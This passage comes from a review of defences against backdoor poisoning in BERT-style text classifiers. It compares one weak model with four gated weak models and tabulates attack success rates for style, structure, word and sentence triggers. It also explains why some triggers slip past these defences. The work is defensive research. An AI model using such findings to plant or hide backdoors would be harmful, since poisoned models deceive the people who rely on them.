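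A rare trigger can also be hard to distinguish from easy clean features. At a poison rate of 1%, the defence still blocked the patch and blended-picture triggers, but clean accuracy was relatively low. The researchers attribute this to the shallow branch absorbing some easily learned clean images along with the trigger.

### Triggers that one weak model misses

The strongest evidence against relying on one weak model comes from *Two Heads are Better than One* (Graf, Liu and Chen, 2024), which reruns denoised product of experts and compares it with a version that has four weak models. In the new version, a small gating network sets the weight of each weak model for each text. Before the main training, each weak model is trained to recognise one kind of trigger, using a small clean dataset that the defender has poisoned with triggers that need not match the attacker's.

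They used SST-2, the offensive tweets (OffensEval) and TREC, a set of questions in six categories. With one weak model, the ASR for inserted words was at most 9.3% on all three datasets, and for an inserted sentence at most 24.1%. The other triggers were harder to stop:

| Dataset | Trigger | No defence | One weak model | Four weak models | Unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Structure | 95.6% | 90.6% | 40.0% | 27.2% |
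| SST-2 | Style | 86.4% | 85.1% | 61.3% | 17.4% |
| SST-2 | All four triggers | 90.0% | 53.7% | 44.7% | 16.8% |
| OffensEval | Structure | 98.1% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| OffensEval | Style | 84.1% | 82.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| OffensEval | All four triggers | 90.8% | 51.1% | 43.6% | 1.0% |
| TREC | Structure | 100% | 87.2% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| TREC | Style | 59.6% | 58.1% | 28.8% | 2.0% |
| TREC | All four triggers | 86.2% | 85.2% | 10.8% | 6.4% |

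A single weak model was almost useless against the style trigger on every dataset. Yet an undefended BERT learned the style easily, at least on SST-2 and OffensEval. If BERT learns triggers because they are simple, and the weak model is a good measure of simplicity, the weak model should have absorbed the style too. Either the style isn't a simple feature for these models and BERT learns it for other reasons, or a weak model trained alongside BERT is a poor measure of simplicity.

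Some evidence supports the second possibility. In the rerun, the sentence-structure trigger had an ASR of 90.6% on SST-2, compared with 23.0% in the original experiments, which used the same model and poison rate. The defence also mostly failed against this trigger on OffensEval. A failure may therefore reflect the defender's settings and not only the trigger. Tang and colleagues' honeypot also caught the Bible-style trigger, although it used a different loss and they first trained the honeypot alone for an epoch.

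Practice with similar triggers sometimes made a large difference. On TREC, the ASR for the sentence-structure trigger was 99.8% when the four weak models had no practice and 4.2% when they did. The trigger and the poisoned data were the same in both cases, and only how much the weak models had already learned about sentence structures changed. On SST-2, however, practice raised the ASR for this trigger from 12.9% to 40.0%. Graf and colleagues suggest that what the models learn from the practice triggers may transfer better in some cases than in others.

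Mixing triggers tests whether one weak model can absorb several at once. In the four-trigger tests, a third of the triggered texts used the style trigger, a third used the structure trigger, and a third contained inserted words or an inserted sentence. Even if the style and structure triggers had always worked on TREC, they would account for only 67 points of the 85.2% ASR, so the inserted words and sentence must have worked at least 56% of the time on average. When they were the only triggers, a single weak model had kept their ASRs to 5.2% and 24.1%. Adding harder triggers therefore made the weak model miss easy ones.

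Having several triggers doesn't always cause this problem. When the TREC data contained word, sentence and structure triggers but no style trigger, one weak model kept the overall ASR to 14.5%. Half of those triggered texts used the structure trigger, so its ASR was at most 29%, compared with 87.2% when it was the only trigger. Its poison rate was also lower in the mixture, at 10% instead of 20%, which may have changed which model learned it.

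*Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) found that several triggers can coexist in image classifiers, which undermines defences built to find a single shortcut. A weak model that learns the easiest trigger first may leave the main model to learn the others. The defender would then need to catch triggers that are not the simplest feature in the data.
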